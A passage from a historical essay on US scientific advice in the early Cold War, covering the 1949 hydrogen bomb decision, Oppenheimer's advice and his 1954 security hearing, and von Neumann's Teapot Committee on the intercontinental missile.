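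The annexes were also in tension. Fermi and Rabi wanted to renounce the Super only if others did, which makes sense if a Soviet monopoly would matter. Yet they agreed with the majority that atomic bombs were an adequate reply to a Soviet Super. Galison and Bernstein complain that neither group explained its thinking on this, or why members who had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 now wanted none.

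The General Advisory Committee (GAC) objected on moral grounds that the Super, as the proposed hydrogen bomb was known, could only be a weapon for killing civilians on a vast scale. This objection depended on the technical premise, which Fermi and Rabi stated openly, that the weapon was an advantage only if it was at least a hundred times as powerful as an ordinary atomic bomb. The effects of a bomb that powerful could not be confined to a military target. If smaller hydrogen bombs were worth building, the objection would apply to them no more than to the atomic bombs that the GAC wanted more of.

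### The case for the Super

Teller had written to Fermi in October 1945 that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, American scientists could not prevent it, only delay it by some years. He thought international control would be more stable if negotiators knew the full extent of the danger. In October 1949 he told colleagues at Los Alamos that the United States must either develop the Super as early as possible or be able to say with reasonable confidence that it was not feasible.

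That last clause gave even people who hated the weapon a reason to work on it. Someone who hoped the Super was impossible still needed to know whether it was, because a Soviet laboratory might find out first. Teller believed that if the Soviet Union demonstrated a Super before the United States had one, "our situation will be hopeless". The GAC's proposal would have left the Americans not knowing whether the weapon was possible, and nobody in Washington knew what Soviet physicists were doing.

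Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, lobbied Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. They argued that the Soviet Union could not easily catch up in ordinary atomic bombs and so had every incentive to go straight to the Super. They added that Pyotr Kapitza, a leading Soviet physicist, was an expert on the light elements. The point about incentives was reasonable, but Kapitza's expertise was poor evidence because he had left the Soviet bomb project in 1945 and lost his institute the following year.

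Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, gave Truman the fullest argument for the hydrogen bomb. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) wrote that the country had to be "as completely armed as any possible enemy". He argued that a "government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds, so if the United States renounced it unilaterally, the Soviet Union might become the only country to have it. He did not think the Kremlin would believe a public renunciation. And if the United States reversed its decision during a crisis, that might look like a declaration of hostile intent.

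Strauss also corrected the Commission's warning to Truman that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere. New studies put the number at many hundreds. He added that the Commission was competent to judge feasibility and cost, while military value was a matter for the Defense Department. He then gave his own opinion that the bomb could be critically useful against a large army.

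McMahon attacked the moral argument by asking Truman what difference it made whether one Super or 143 fission bombs scorched a thousand square miles. The question was awkward for the GAC, which was asking for more fission bombs. Conant had told his colleagues that there were grades of morality, and DuBridge answered the charge by saying that a country already in a bad moral position had no reason to make it worse. That is a fair reply, but it implies that the two weapons differ in degree, whereas the majority had put the Super "in a totally different category".

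The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb when the United States did not. They thought it might deter war, and that for very large explosions it would use ore and factories more efficiently than fission bombs. They wrote that these considerations "decisively outweigh" the moral objections. In January they added that they did not intend to destroy large cities for their own sake, only targets necessary for winning. They did not identify military targets that needed so large a bomb, and the head of the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Commission admitted privately that analysts had not thought hard about its use. Still, the bomb had two military advantages, since one aircraft could destroy a city if it got through the defences, and a crew could miss by miles and still destroy the target.

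John von Neumann also wanted the Super. Oppenheimer later quoted him as saying, "I don't think any weapon can be too large," and von Neumann's conduct is consistent with the remark. He had joined Teller in pressing for a conference on the Super in 1946, and he kept working on the calculations in 1950 when the results discouraged nearly everyone else.

### Truman's decision

The commissioners voted three to two against developing the bomb. In *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (1949), a letter and memorandum of 9 November, David Lilienthal and two colleagues advised against developing it at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to develop the bomb if that failed. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the five, voted with Lilienthal but described himself as "keenly aware of my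 lack of special competence in this field". He preferred to start by refusing, partly because the government could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead.

Truman passed the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Johnson favoured the bomb, so Acheson's view was decisive. Acheson discussed it with Oppenheimer and was baffled. He asked an associate how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Oppenheimer then dropped his plan to appeal to the president.

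The three men met as a committee only twice. At the second meeting, on 31 January 1950, they recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and then saw Truman for seven minutes. He had already remarked that the Joint Chiefs' January paper "made a lot of sense". That day he announced that the Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman Library, 1950). In a poll around the same time, 73 per cent approved and 18 per cent did not, although about half would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

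On paper, Truman had ordered the Commission only to find out whether the weapon was feasible. Acheson had wanted the recommendation to put off any decision on production, but he gave way to Johnson. According to Foster's later Defense Department memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the order went beyond feasibility and provided for work on the casing, fuses and aircraft at the same time. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the strategic review that Truman commissioned the same day, quotes an earlier warning that a feasibility programme might prejudge "the more fundamental decisions". The programme soon did so. On 10 March Truman secretly approved preparations for production, although nobody yet knew how to make the bomb. He had learned in the meantime that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy.

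Galison and Bernstein conclude that the scientists on both sides failed to sway Truman and Acheson, who decided according to their own values and their sense of public opinion. This is a convincing account of why Truman decided as he did, but a less convincing one of why the decision came before him. Strauss believed that his memorandum of early October had started the debate, and Lawrence and Alvarez went to McMahon within days of it. Without them, Truman might not have had to decide that winter. The GAC's technical advice also helped the case for the bomb, which its members cannot have wanted, since Strauss listed the better than even chance of success first among his reasons for building it.

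### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Better than even chance of an American weapon within five years | GAC, October 1949 | First full test in November 1952; a bomb that aircraft could carry in March 1954 |
| Development might take about two years | Strauss, November 1949 | Nearly three years from Truman's order to the first test |
| The Soviet Union may be ahead | Lawrence and Alvarez, October 1949 | The first comparable Soviet test came three years after the American one |
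| "By no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade | GAC majority, October 1949 | It took six years |
| Unlikely within the next five years | A panel under Oppenheimer, winter of 1950 to 1951 | It took about two years |

The GAC's estimate of the odds held up, but the bomb that worked used a different design from the one it had assessed. In 1950 calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the reaction in the original design would die out. Estimates of the tritium needed kept rising, and in November Dean told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up a hundred or more atomic bombs. Eleven months earlier, DuBridge had put the number at eight. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different arrangement in which a small fission explosion could set off a fusion explosion of any size. Oppenheimer called it "technically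 sweet" and supported it.

The first test of the idea, on 1 November 1952, yielded ten megatons. The Soviet Union exploded a device with some fusion fuel in August 1953, and Strauss took this as proof that he had been right to fear a race. York disagrees, because the device yielded only a few hundred kilotons, probably less than a pure fission bomb the Americans had tested the previous November, and its design could not be scaled up indefinitely. The Soviet Union first tested a true superbomb in November 1955, twenty months after the United States first tested one that an aircraft could carry.

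The GAC was wrong about smaller hydrogen bombs. The new arrangement made thermonuclear weapons of moderate yield practical, and they came to make up most of the American arsenal. The W76 warhead, which American submarines have carried since the late 1970s, yields about 100 kilotons. The mistake was understandable in 1949, when every design needed large amounts of tritium, but "no chance" was too strong for a weapon that nobody knew how to build. With smaller weapons available, it was no longer true that hydrogen bombs were useful only for destroying whole cities, though that objection still held for the multi-megaton bombs that came first.

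The GAC's forecast about world opinion was more accurate. Fallout from the American test of March 1954, which was nearly twice as powerful as predicted, made Japanese fishermen ill and killed one. After the protests that followed, Eisenhower worried that the world would think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But fallout caused much of this anger, whereas the GAC had expected the weapon's mere existence to cause it.

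### York's counterfactual

York argues that the risk would have been small if Truman had taken the GAC's advice, even if the Soviet Union had ignored American restraint. He supposes that the United States would instead have improved its fission bombs and boosters, as the GAC recommended in Part I of its report.

The Americans would still have tested their 500-kiloton fission bomb by November 1952. With its test of August 1953, the Soviet Union would then have only matched the United States in the damage one bomb could do. American analysts would have found fusion products in the debris, and the government would have started a crash programme with wider support than the real one had in 1950. The programme would also have had better computers and the results of the booster test. York assumes the work would have taken about as long as it actually did, or somewhat less, and so puts the first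 American superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

He considers two possibilities for the Soviet Union. In his "worst plausible" world, it tests a superbomb in November 1955, as it did in reality. The two countries' first tests are within months of each other, and since turning a prototype into a large force takes several years, America's greater production capacity matters more than the date of the first test. In the world he thinks most probable, Soviet designers do not succeed until 1957 or 1958, because without an American explosion in 1952 they have no evidence that a much better design exists and no fallout to analyse. In either case, the American stock of fission bombs protects the country in the meantime.

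In return, the United States would have gained a chance that the superbomb would arrive late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to limit it. York puts this chance at much less than even, but thinks the benefit would have been great enough to justify a small risk.

Soviet records opened since the Cold War weaken the case that mutual restraint was possible. The Soviet government ordered its physicists to study a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, more than a year before its first atomic test, partly because of information from Fuchs. By the end of that year, a group that included Andrei Sakharov had the basic idea for the device tested in August 1953. American restraint in 1950 could not have prevented a programme that already existed. But the Soviet government ordered that device built on 26 February 1950, four weeks after Truman's announcement, so the announcement may have hastened the order.

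This weakens York's estimate of the risk less, because he had already assumed that the Soviet Union would go ahead. It affects his choice of the most probable world more. Soviet designers arrived at an idea like Teller and Ulam's in the spring of 1954, and later denied that American fallout had helped them. If they were right, one of York's two reasons for expecting a delay disappears. His other reason still holds, because they did know that the Americans had produced a far larger explosion than their own.

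The importance of that knowledge depends partly on how hard the idea was to find. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, thought the American discovery was an unpredictable inspiration. On that view, Soviet physicists might have needed years more without a hint. Teller described it as a natural result of earlier work, which makes an early Soviet success more likely. Both men had a motive for their accounts, because they disagreed about whether Los Alamos had been too slow. Teller complained that it had, and Bethe was defending the laboratory against that charge, which others used against Oppenheimer in 1954.

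York's argument is also almost entirely about military balance, but several advocates had other concerns. Dean had warned that giving the Soviet Union a possible monopoly might shake the confidence of America's friends in Western Europe. In York's worst plausible world, the Soviet Union has the only superbomb for up to five months. That might have mattered little militarily, but the alarm over Sputnik in 1957 suggests that the news would have alarmed Americans.

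Finally, York knew the dates of the Soviet tests, which Truman could not have known when he made his decision. In October 1949 John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, described American ignorance of Soviet efforts as "so nearly complete" that the laboratory should stop assuming any timetable for them. An adviser at the time could not have ruled out a Soviet superbomb in 1952 or 1953. The GAC would have answered that atomic bombs could deter a Soviet superbomb that early too, and York's case depends on this judgement as much as on the test dates.

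The conditional pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed would have reduced the risk of deception, because the United States could have resumed work after detecting a Soviet test. The commissioners had told Truman they believed they could detect the first one. In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush returned to the idea and recommended postponing the first American test while the government sought a ban on all such tests. The panel found no support in Washington, and the test went ahead that November.

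## Oppenheimer's advice on battlefield weapons and air defence, and the 1954 hearing

Truman's order of January 1950 did not settle how the United States should use its fission bombs. Besides chairing the GAC, Oppenheimer sat on several military panels, where he argued against relying on an all-out attack on Soviet cities. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the Air Force's long-range bombers, had built its plans around such an attack.

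### Nuclear weapons for the battlefield

In May 1946 Oppenheimer told Truman that the "overwhelming effectiveness" of atomic weapons lay in bombarding cities. By 1948 he wanted weapons small enough to use against armies. Borghi (2019) attributes the change to his doubts about the hydrogen bomb and his dislike of the war plans. One 1948 plan called for dropping fifty bombs on twenty Soviet cities, which would have used the entire stockpile that spring. Oppenheimer later said that to understand his conduct one should look at the Air Force's plans for 1951, which he called "the goddamnest thing I ever saw".

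Oppenheimer's case for battlefield nuclear weapons was both technical and strategic. Tests in the Pacific in 1948 had indicated that smaller bombs were practical and affordable. He thought a modest army with such bombs could hold off a much larger Soviet one, and that Western Europeans would resist more firmly if their defence did not begin with the destruction of Soviet cities and end with reprisals on London and Paris. "Battle could be brought back to the battlefield," he said. In December 1950 a Defense Department panel under Oppenheimer advised giving priority to fission bombs. Its other eleven members, including three generals and an admiral, all endorsed the report.

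Project Vista took the idea furthest. In 1951 the armed services asked the California Institute of Technology, whose president, Lee DuBridge, was a GAC member, to study how to defend Western Europe. Oppenheimer joined late and drafted the fifth chapter, on atomic weapons. The draft proposed setting aside a large share of the stockpile for use against Soviet forces in Europe. It also proposed that the United States not bomb Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union attacked Western cities first.

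Air Force leaders objected strongly to the second proposal. Late in 1951 Oppenheimer, DuBridge and two colleagues flew to Paris to explain the study to Eisenhower, who then commanded NATO's forces. General Lauris Norstad, the senior American airman there, disliked the chapter, so they revised it to address his complaints, dropping the pledge about cities and presenting battlefield weapons as an addition to strategic bombing. The final report of February 1952 still recommended reserving a third of the stockpile for Europe. The Air Force suppressed it anyway, and it remained out of public view until the early 1980s.

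Vista probably changed little by itself. Truman had already authorised a large expansion in the production of battlefield weapons before he could have read it, and the Army had issued a field manual on their use in November 1951. Oppenheimer's earlier lobbying mattered more. Walter Whitman, who had served with him on the GAC, testified that Oppenheimer had "educated" practically all the officers concerned about uses of atomic weapons other than strategic bombing. Borghi cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who thinks the scientists succeeded partly because they had a monopoly on information about the weapons. If so, the officers could not easily check what the scientists told them.

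The technical claim held up, and the United States eventually kept thousands of these weapons in Western Europe. The strategic claim failed. It depended on an American lead in numbers and quality that the Soviet Union later eliminated, and on a nuclear battle staying on the battlefield. An army using atomic bombs in a densely populated country would destroy many cities even if it did not aim at them. In Carte Blanche, a NATO exercise in June 1955, air forces simulated more than 300 nuclear explosions, mostly over West Germany. Press reports put the simulated German death toll at 1.7 million.

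### The Arctic warning line

The second piece of advice concerned the defence of the United States. According to Noble's *SAGE System*, Truman approved a study of air defence, Project Charles, over the Air Force's objections. The study's members reported in 1951 that existing defences could not cope with Soviet bombers carrying atomic weapons. In the summer of 1952 another group met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory under the physicist Jerrold Zacharias. Oppenheimer took part, as did Isidor Rabi of the GAC and Charles Lauritsen, a Caltech physicist who had worked on Vista.

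The Lincoln group recommended a chain of radars across the far north of Alaska and Canada, because radars near the main northern border of the United States would give only minutes of warning. The line the Air Force eventually built ran about 200 miles north of the Arctic Circle, some 1,400 miles from that border. A jet bomber flying at 500 miles an hour would need nearly three hours to cover that distance, enough time for fighters to get into position and for people to take shelter.

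It was harder to say whether the line was worth its cost. If a hundred bombers attacked with one bomb each and the defenders shot down seventy, that would be an extraordinary success by the standards of the Second World War, but thirty bombs would still arrive. The scientists could reply that losing thirty cities was better than losing a hundred, and that an enemy who couldn't tell which thirty would be hit had less reason to attack. But the Air Force could argue that the same money would buy bombers able to destroy the enemy's aircraft before they took off.

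The government did take the advice on air defence. Eisenhower approved the Distant Early Warning Line in February 1954 and assigned it to the Air Force. Physics Today's *Scientists security and lessons from the cold war* describes 58 stations along a 3,000-mile arc when the line opened in July 1957, and gives one estimate of its lifetime cost, $7 billion in 2004 dollars. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and radars built to find aircraft were no use against such missiles. But bombers remained a threat, and the warning also gave SAC's aircraft time to leave their bases.

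### Candour about the arms race

The third piece of advice came from the State Department's Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, the group that had wanted to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, two other private citizens and Allen Dulles of the CIA as the consultants. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, was the panel's secretary.

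The panel reported in January 1953, as Eisenhower took office. Its members saw little hope of a disarmament treaty soon, and recommended telling the American public frankly how fast the arms race was moving and how much damage both sides could soon do. They also asked for closer consultation with allies and more attention to continental defence. Oppenheimer made the same case publicly that July in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953), published in Foreign Affairs. He argued that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not, in any deep strategic sense, make up for the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. He also compared the two powers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life.

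This argument about diminishing returns required very little physics. If 2,000 bombs can destroy every city worth attacking, a rival's extra 18,000 cannot prevent that unless they are used to destroy the 2,000 first. That exception mattered to the Air Force, which planned to attack Soviet bombers on the ground. Eisenhower liked the idea of candour and had his staff work on a speech for months, but when he addressed the United Nations in December 1953, he gave no figures for the stockpile and concentrated on peaceful uses of atomic energy.

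### The Air Force's objections

SAC stood to lose from all three proposals. A battlefield stockpile would take fissionable material that its bombers could have carried. A radar network would compete for money, and air defence's share of the Air Force's research budget had already risen from about 10 per cent in fiscal 1950 to 25 per cent in 1952. Candour might lead voters to ask whether threatening Soviet cities made them any safer. The same few scientists were also repeatedly involved. David Griggs, a geophysicist who had been the Air Force's chief scientist, testified about a group called ZORC, whose letters stood for Zacharias, Oppenheimer, Rabi and Charles Lauritsen. Griggs said that Zacharias had written the name on a blackboard at a meeting and had told him that Oppenheimer wanted to give up the strategic air arm for the sake of world peace. Zacharias contradicted him under oath.

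The suspicion was unfair, but there was a serious strategic argument behind it. Major General Roscoe Wilson testified that "the masters in the Kremlin cannot risk the loss of their base" and that only air power could attack it (reprinted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). If he was right, the bombers kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe, where it greatly outnumbered the defenders. A promise to spare Soviet cities would then remove the main check on Stalin in the hope that he would show similar restraint, and no radar line could make up for that loss. Airmen could add that the bombers already existed, whereas the battlefield weapons and the air defence were mostly plans.

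Neither side could prove its case, because both cases depended on predictions about Soviet leaders. Wilson had the stronger argument about how the Soviet Union might respond to a pledge, and Oppenheimer had the stronger one about what would happen once it had enough bombs to retaliate. But Wilson also treated the disagreement as a security matter. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he told the 1954 hearing that he had felt compelled to report to the Air Force's director of intelligence "a pattern of action that was simply not helpful to national defense". One of his examples was that Oppenheimer had resisted some of the devices proposed for detecting a Soviet atomic test, although the Air Force had detected the first such test within days.

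### The hearing of 1954

In November 1953 William Borden, who had recently left the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. On 23 December the Atomic Energy Commission, now under Lewis Strauss, sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges. Most of them concerned his Communist friends and relatives before and during the war. The last alleged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb even after Truman's decision, had persuaded other scientists not to work on it, and had "definitely slowed down its development".

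Oppenheimer asked for a hearing, which ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954 before a board of three men, the industrialist Thomas Morgan, the chemist Ward Evans and Gordon Gray, a university president and former Secretary of the Army. Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, acted like a prosecutor. He refused to tell Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, which witnesses he would call, and he could use secret files that Garrison had no clearance to read.

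Robb used those files to challenge Oppenheimer's testimony. Oppenheimer testified that the GAC had been united in October 1949 and that he had not known the view of its absent member, Glenn Seaborg. Robb then produced Seaborg's letter, dated two weeks before the meeting. Time prints the exchange in which Oppenheimer then admitted that what he had told the board was not true. Robb also asked whether the GAC had opposed only a crash programme, as Oppenheimer suggested, and read him the statement in the annex he had signed that a super bomb should never be produced. Oppenheimer conceded that the GAC "opposed the program".

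He did even worse on an episode from 1943 that had nothing to do with strategy. A friend, Haakon Chevalier, had told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he reported the approach only months later and gave security officers a false story to protect Chevalier. Garrison's brief accepted the board's description of Oppenheimer's conduct in 1943 as arrogance about his own judgement of other people's loyalty.

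Forty people testified, 32 of them for Oppenheimer. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954), 36 witnesses other than Oppenheimer and his wife said he was loyal. Only Borden directly accused him of disloyalty. Groves said he would be "amazed" if Oppenheimer ever committed a disloyal act, but that he would not clear him under the law as he read it, because even a 5 or 10 per cent chance of danger was enough to refuse. James Conant disputed the charge that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb out of sympathy for the Soviet Union, arguing that such sympathy would also have shown in his other advice, and it had not. Vista supports Conant's argument, since a Soviet sympathiser would have been unlikely to propose using atomic bombs against the Soviet army.

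Von Neumann, who had wanted the hydrogen bomb as much as Teller had, testified for Oppenheimer. He said they had disagreed but he did not doubt Oppenheimer's good faith. He partly excused Oppenheimer's conduct in 1943, saying the war had suddenly exposed scientists to spies and secrecy, which were new to all of them.

Teller, testifying against Oppenheimer, did not call him disloyal either, but said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". When Gray pressed him, Teller said he saw no reason to deny clearance on grounds of intent, but if it was a question of the "wisdom and judgment" Oppenheimer had shown since 1945, "one would be wiser not to grant clearance". On Teller's test, an adviser could lose clearance because his policy advice was wrong, or because his opponents thought it was.

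All three members of the board found Oppenheimer loyal, but Gray and Morgan voted against him and Evans dissented. The majority gave four grounds: disregard for the security system, susceptibility to influence, lack of candour in his testimony, and "sufficiently disturbing" conduct over the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June, a day before his consultant's contract was due to expire, the Commission upheld the result by four votes to one. Henry Smyth, still its only physicist, dissented. The Commission's majority relied on defects of character and on his associations, and said it had attached no importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate.

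That disclaimer is hard to accept in full. The Commission had known most of the personal history when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. Whitman reviewed Oppenheimer's file again in 1953 and recommended keeping him as a Defense Department consultant. He testified that the file had contained every charge in the Commission's letter except the one about the hydrogen bomb. But Eisenhower had tightened the security rules in 1953, and the hearing exposed false statements, so a strict board might have refused clearance even to an adviser who had never displeased the Air Force.

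Oppenheimer died in 1967, and in December 2022 Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) describes the original process as flawed and contrary to the Commission's regulations. Among other things, the FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss. Granholm's order dealt with the procedure and did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

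### The effect on later advisers

Oppenheimer's own loss is the best documented. He never regained his clearance and did not advise the government on weapons again. Smyth left the Commission that autumn. The Commission published the 992-page transcript in June 1954, although the board had assured each witness that the Commission would not release it. Witnesses in later cases therefore had reason to doubt such assurances.

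Scientists who opposed the verdict usually kept their careers. At Los Alamos, 492 people, more than half of the scientific staff, signed a protest to the president. Von Neumann became an atomic energy commissioner in 1955. Rabi and Zacharias, two of the four supposed members of ZORC, joined PSAC in 1957. Teller kept his influence in Washington but lost many of his friends among physicists.

The claim that other advisers became more timid rests on inference. In June 1954 the council of the American Physical Society warned that a scientist who feared such treatment might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". The Federation of American Scientists also reported that its Illinois members feared physicists would soon face charges of having associated with Oppenheimer. These were predictions by people who were angry about the verdict. Historians have often concluded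 that scientists learned to keep to technical questions and leave strategy alone. This is plausible, but a physicist who softens a report or declines to join a panel seldom records the reason. Some of those who stayed did keep speaking out, and within four years members of PSAC were openly disputing the Air Force's case against a nuclear test ban.

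## Von Neumann and the intercontinental missile

On 10 February 1954, two months before the Oppenheimer hearing opened, a committee under John von Neumann advised the Air Force to build an intercontinental ballistic missile. Its engines burn for only the first few minutes, then it coasts above the atmosphere and falls on a target some 5,000 miles away. In the 1950s there was no defence against it. The Air Force had known about the idea since the war but had done little with it.

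### Why the Air Force waited

Money was short after 1945, and the Air Force spent most of what it had on bombers. In June 1947 its planners ranked long-range missiles fourth, behind missiles for air defence and for arming bombers and fighters. That year the Air Force cancelled a rocket project at the aircraft company Convair because it expected nothing useful from the work for at least eight years. Schwiebert (1964), in *USAF's Ballistic Missiles*, points out that leading scientists shared this caution. The aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán and his advisory group had concluded in 1945 that ballistic missiles were a long way off, and Vannevar Bush still doubted their value in 1949. When General John Sessums argued for a stronger programme before a panel of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board in 1950, the members, by his account, laughed him out of the room and all but asked whether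 he was selling a meteorite.

The joke had some truth in it. A warhead falling back into the atmosphere would become so hot that no known material could protect it. The accuracy required was just as discouraging. The German V-2 had missed by ten miles at a range of 200, or one part in twenty. When the Air Force revived the Convair project in 1951 under the name Atlas, it asked for a missile that could carry an 8,000-pound warhead 5,000 nautical miles and land within 1,500 feet of the target half the time, according to Neufeld's official history (1990). That is one part in 20,000, a thousand times better than the V-2. General Bernard Schriever, who later ran the programme, estimated that a missile designed in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines.

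Historians disagree about what caused the delay. In the 1970s, Edmund Beard blamed officers who were attached to piloted aircraft. Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, thinks the weakness of early atomic bombs and the difficulty of building the rocket mattered more. His explanation works well up to 1952 but less well after that. As he acknowledges, the Air Force's development command had been asking for a faster programme since 1951, and headquarters had resisted. In June 1953, seven months after the first hydrogen bomb test, headquarters was still asking for "a slowed-down budgeting plan".

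### The prospect of a light warhead

The device tested in November 1952 weighed 82 tons, too heavy for any missile. But in March 1953, Teller and von Neumann told the Scientific Advisory Board that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could yield a megaton, fifty times the yield of the fission warhead first planned for Atlas.

Schriever, then a colonel, was in the audience. He went to Princeton in May to make sure he had understood von Neumann correctly. Trevor Gardner, the new assistant for research and development to the Secretary of the Air Force, made the same trip twelve days later. A panel of the Scientific Advisory Board then studied the question from June to October and confirmed the prediction. Von Neumann chaired that panel, and Gardner next chose him to lead the committee that would decide what the prediction meant for missiles. So the Air Force consulted the same man three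 times, which was a weak check on a forecast that the whole programme depended on. But the forecast proved right on 1 March 1954, three weeks after the committee reported, when the United States successfully tested a much lighter hydrogen bomb that used solid fuel.

The heating problem had also become less serious. In 1952 Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory in California, worked out that a blunt nose would survive better than a sharp one, because the shock wave it pushes ahead of it carries away much of the heat. Gainor thinks historians have given Allen too little credit.

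### The Teapot Committee

Gardner's group was officially the Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee but was known by its code name, as the Teapot Committee. Its eleven members included von Neumann and three men from Caltech, one of them Charles Lauritsen, whom Griggs had counted as a member of ZORC. George Kistiakowsky of Harvard and Jerome Wiesner of MIT both later became science advisers to presidents. The other five were engineers from industry. Gardner later recalled that he had picked people who might win over sceptical officers. He already wanted the missile, so the inquiry was not neutral, although the members were capable of telling him that it could not work.

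The committee first met on 9 November 1953 and compared Atlas with Snark and Navaho, two pilotless aircraft that the Air Force was developing for the same job. Its main conclusions about Atlas were that the missile could be much smaller, because the warhead might weigh only 1,500 pounds, and that the required accuracy could be relaxed from 1,500 feet to "at least two, and probably three, nautical miles". It also concluded that the Air Force could have a working missile in six to eight years with a new organisation in charge.

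The members were less sure about the Soviet Union. Von Neumann believed it might be ahead, and the first draft contained strong language about Soviet missiles. His colleagues would not accept that language because the intelligence was thin. In the final text, the committee acknowledged that it could make no positive estimate and held only that a Soviet lead "certainly cannot be ruled out". Von Neumann added a personal statement of his "grave concern". This was a sensible way to handle the disagreement, since readers could distinguish the committee's judgement from its chairman's. Even so, the possible Soviet lead was the main reason the committee gave for going ahead.

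Two days earlier the RAND physicist Bruno Augenstein had issued a report with similar technical conclusions, including the same warhead weight. He thought a missile could be ready before 1960. The agreement is less significant because Augenstein had briefed the Teapot Committee in December.

### How a bigger bomb made up for poor aim

Since the radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield, going from 20 kilotons to 1 megaton multiplies it by the cube root of 50, or about 3.7. Suppose, for illustration, that the smaller bomb destroys a target if it lands within 1 mile. The larger one then does so within 3.7 miles. Under the usual assumption about how misses scatter, the chances of landing close enough are:

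| CEP | Radius of 1 mile (20 kilotons) | Radius of 3.7 miles (1 megaton) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 mile | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 miles | 7% | 65% |

Even if every missile worked, a commander would have needed about thirty of the smaller weapons, but only three of the larger ones, for a 90 per cent chance of destroying the target with a CEP of 3 miles. Attacking any target with the smaller weapon would therefore have been very expensive.

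The higher yield explains only part of the change in the requirement. The chance of a hit depends only on the ratio of the destructive radius to the CEP, so a radius 3.7 times as large allows a CEP 3.7 times as large with the same chance of a hit. That would have relaxed the Air Force's requirement from 1,500 feet to about 5,500, or roughly a mile. A panel under Clark Millikan of Caltech had recommended one mile in December 1952. The Teapot Committee, which included Millikan, allowed two or three nautical miles, eight to twelve times the original figure.

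The rest of the change came from giving up accuracy that the Air Force may never have needed. As the table shows, a CEP of 1,500 feet makes a hit almost certain even with the smaller bomb. The development command itself told Gardner in 1953 that Atlas and Navaho had some "silly operational requirements." The committee accepted odds of about two in three instead of near certainty so that the designers could use guidance equipment they knew how to build.

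The new requirement also restricted what the missile could attack. A missile built to it would nearly always have missed a hardened bunker, so, like the submarine missile in the Navy's study, it would have been mainly a weapon for attacking cities, whatever the Air Force preferred. The engineers did better than the requirement. Neufeld reports that in the flight tests of 1959, the first operational model of Atlas was considerably more accurate than the one nautical mile expected by then.

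### Ramo-Wooldridge's double role

The committee also wanted to take control of the project away from Convair. In a passage reprinted in the U.S. Air Force's *Report of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee* (1960), it called for a new agency with technical direction by "an unusually competent group of scientists and engineers".

Two members of the committee, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, soon supplied such a group. They had left Hughes Aircraft in September 1953 to start their own company, the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation. In October the Air Force hired the company to provide technical support to the committee, and in September 1954 it made the company responsible for the systems engineering and technical direction of Atlas. Accounts differ on why Gardner had not used an established institution. Schwiebert writes that RAND, Caltech and MIT all had too much government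 work already, whereas Gainor writes that Gardner thought them too close to the Air Force. If Gainor is right, the choice was odd, because Ramo was an old acquaintance of Gardner's.

The Air Force did take precautions. Ramo and Wooldridge left the committee when it continued as a permanent advisory body in 1954, and their company could not build any part of the missile without special permission. These precautions removed the temptation for the company to recommend its own hardware, but they did not change the fact that Ramo and Wooldridge had helped recommend creating a job that their company then got.

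Some evidence suggests that the recommendation was sound anyway. In July 1954, after the two founders had left, von Neumann's committee agreed unanimously that no aircraft company had enough scientific depth to take charge. Schriever considered giving the work to a single manufacturer or to a university laboratory, but decided that Ramo-Wooldridge could recruit better scientists than a manufacturer and manage industry better than a university laboratory. The aircraft companies complained bitterly, but they wanted the contract themselves.

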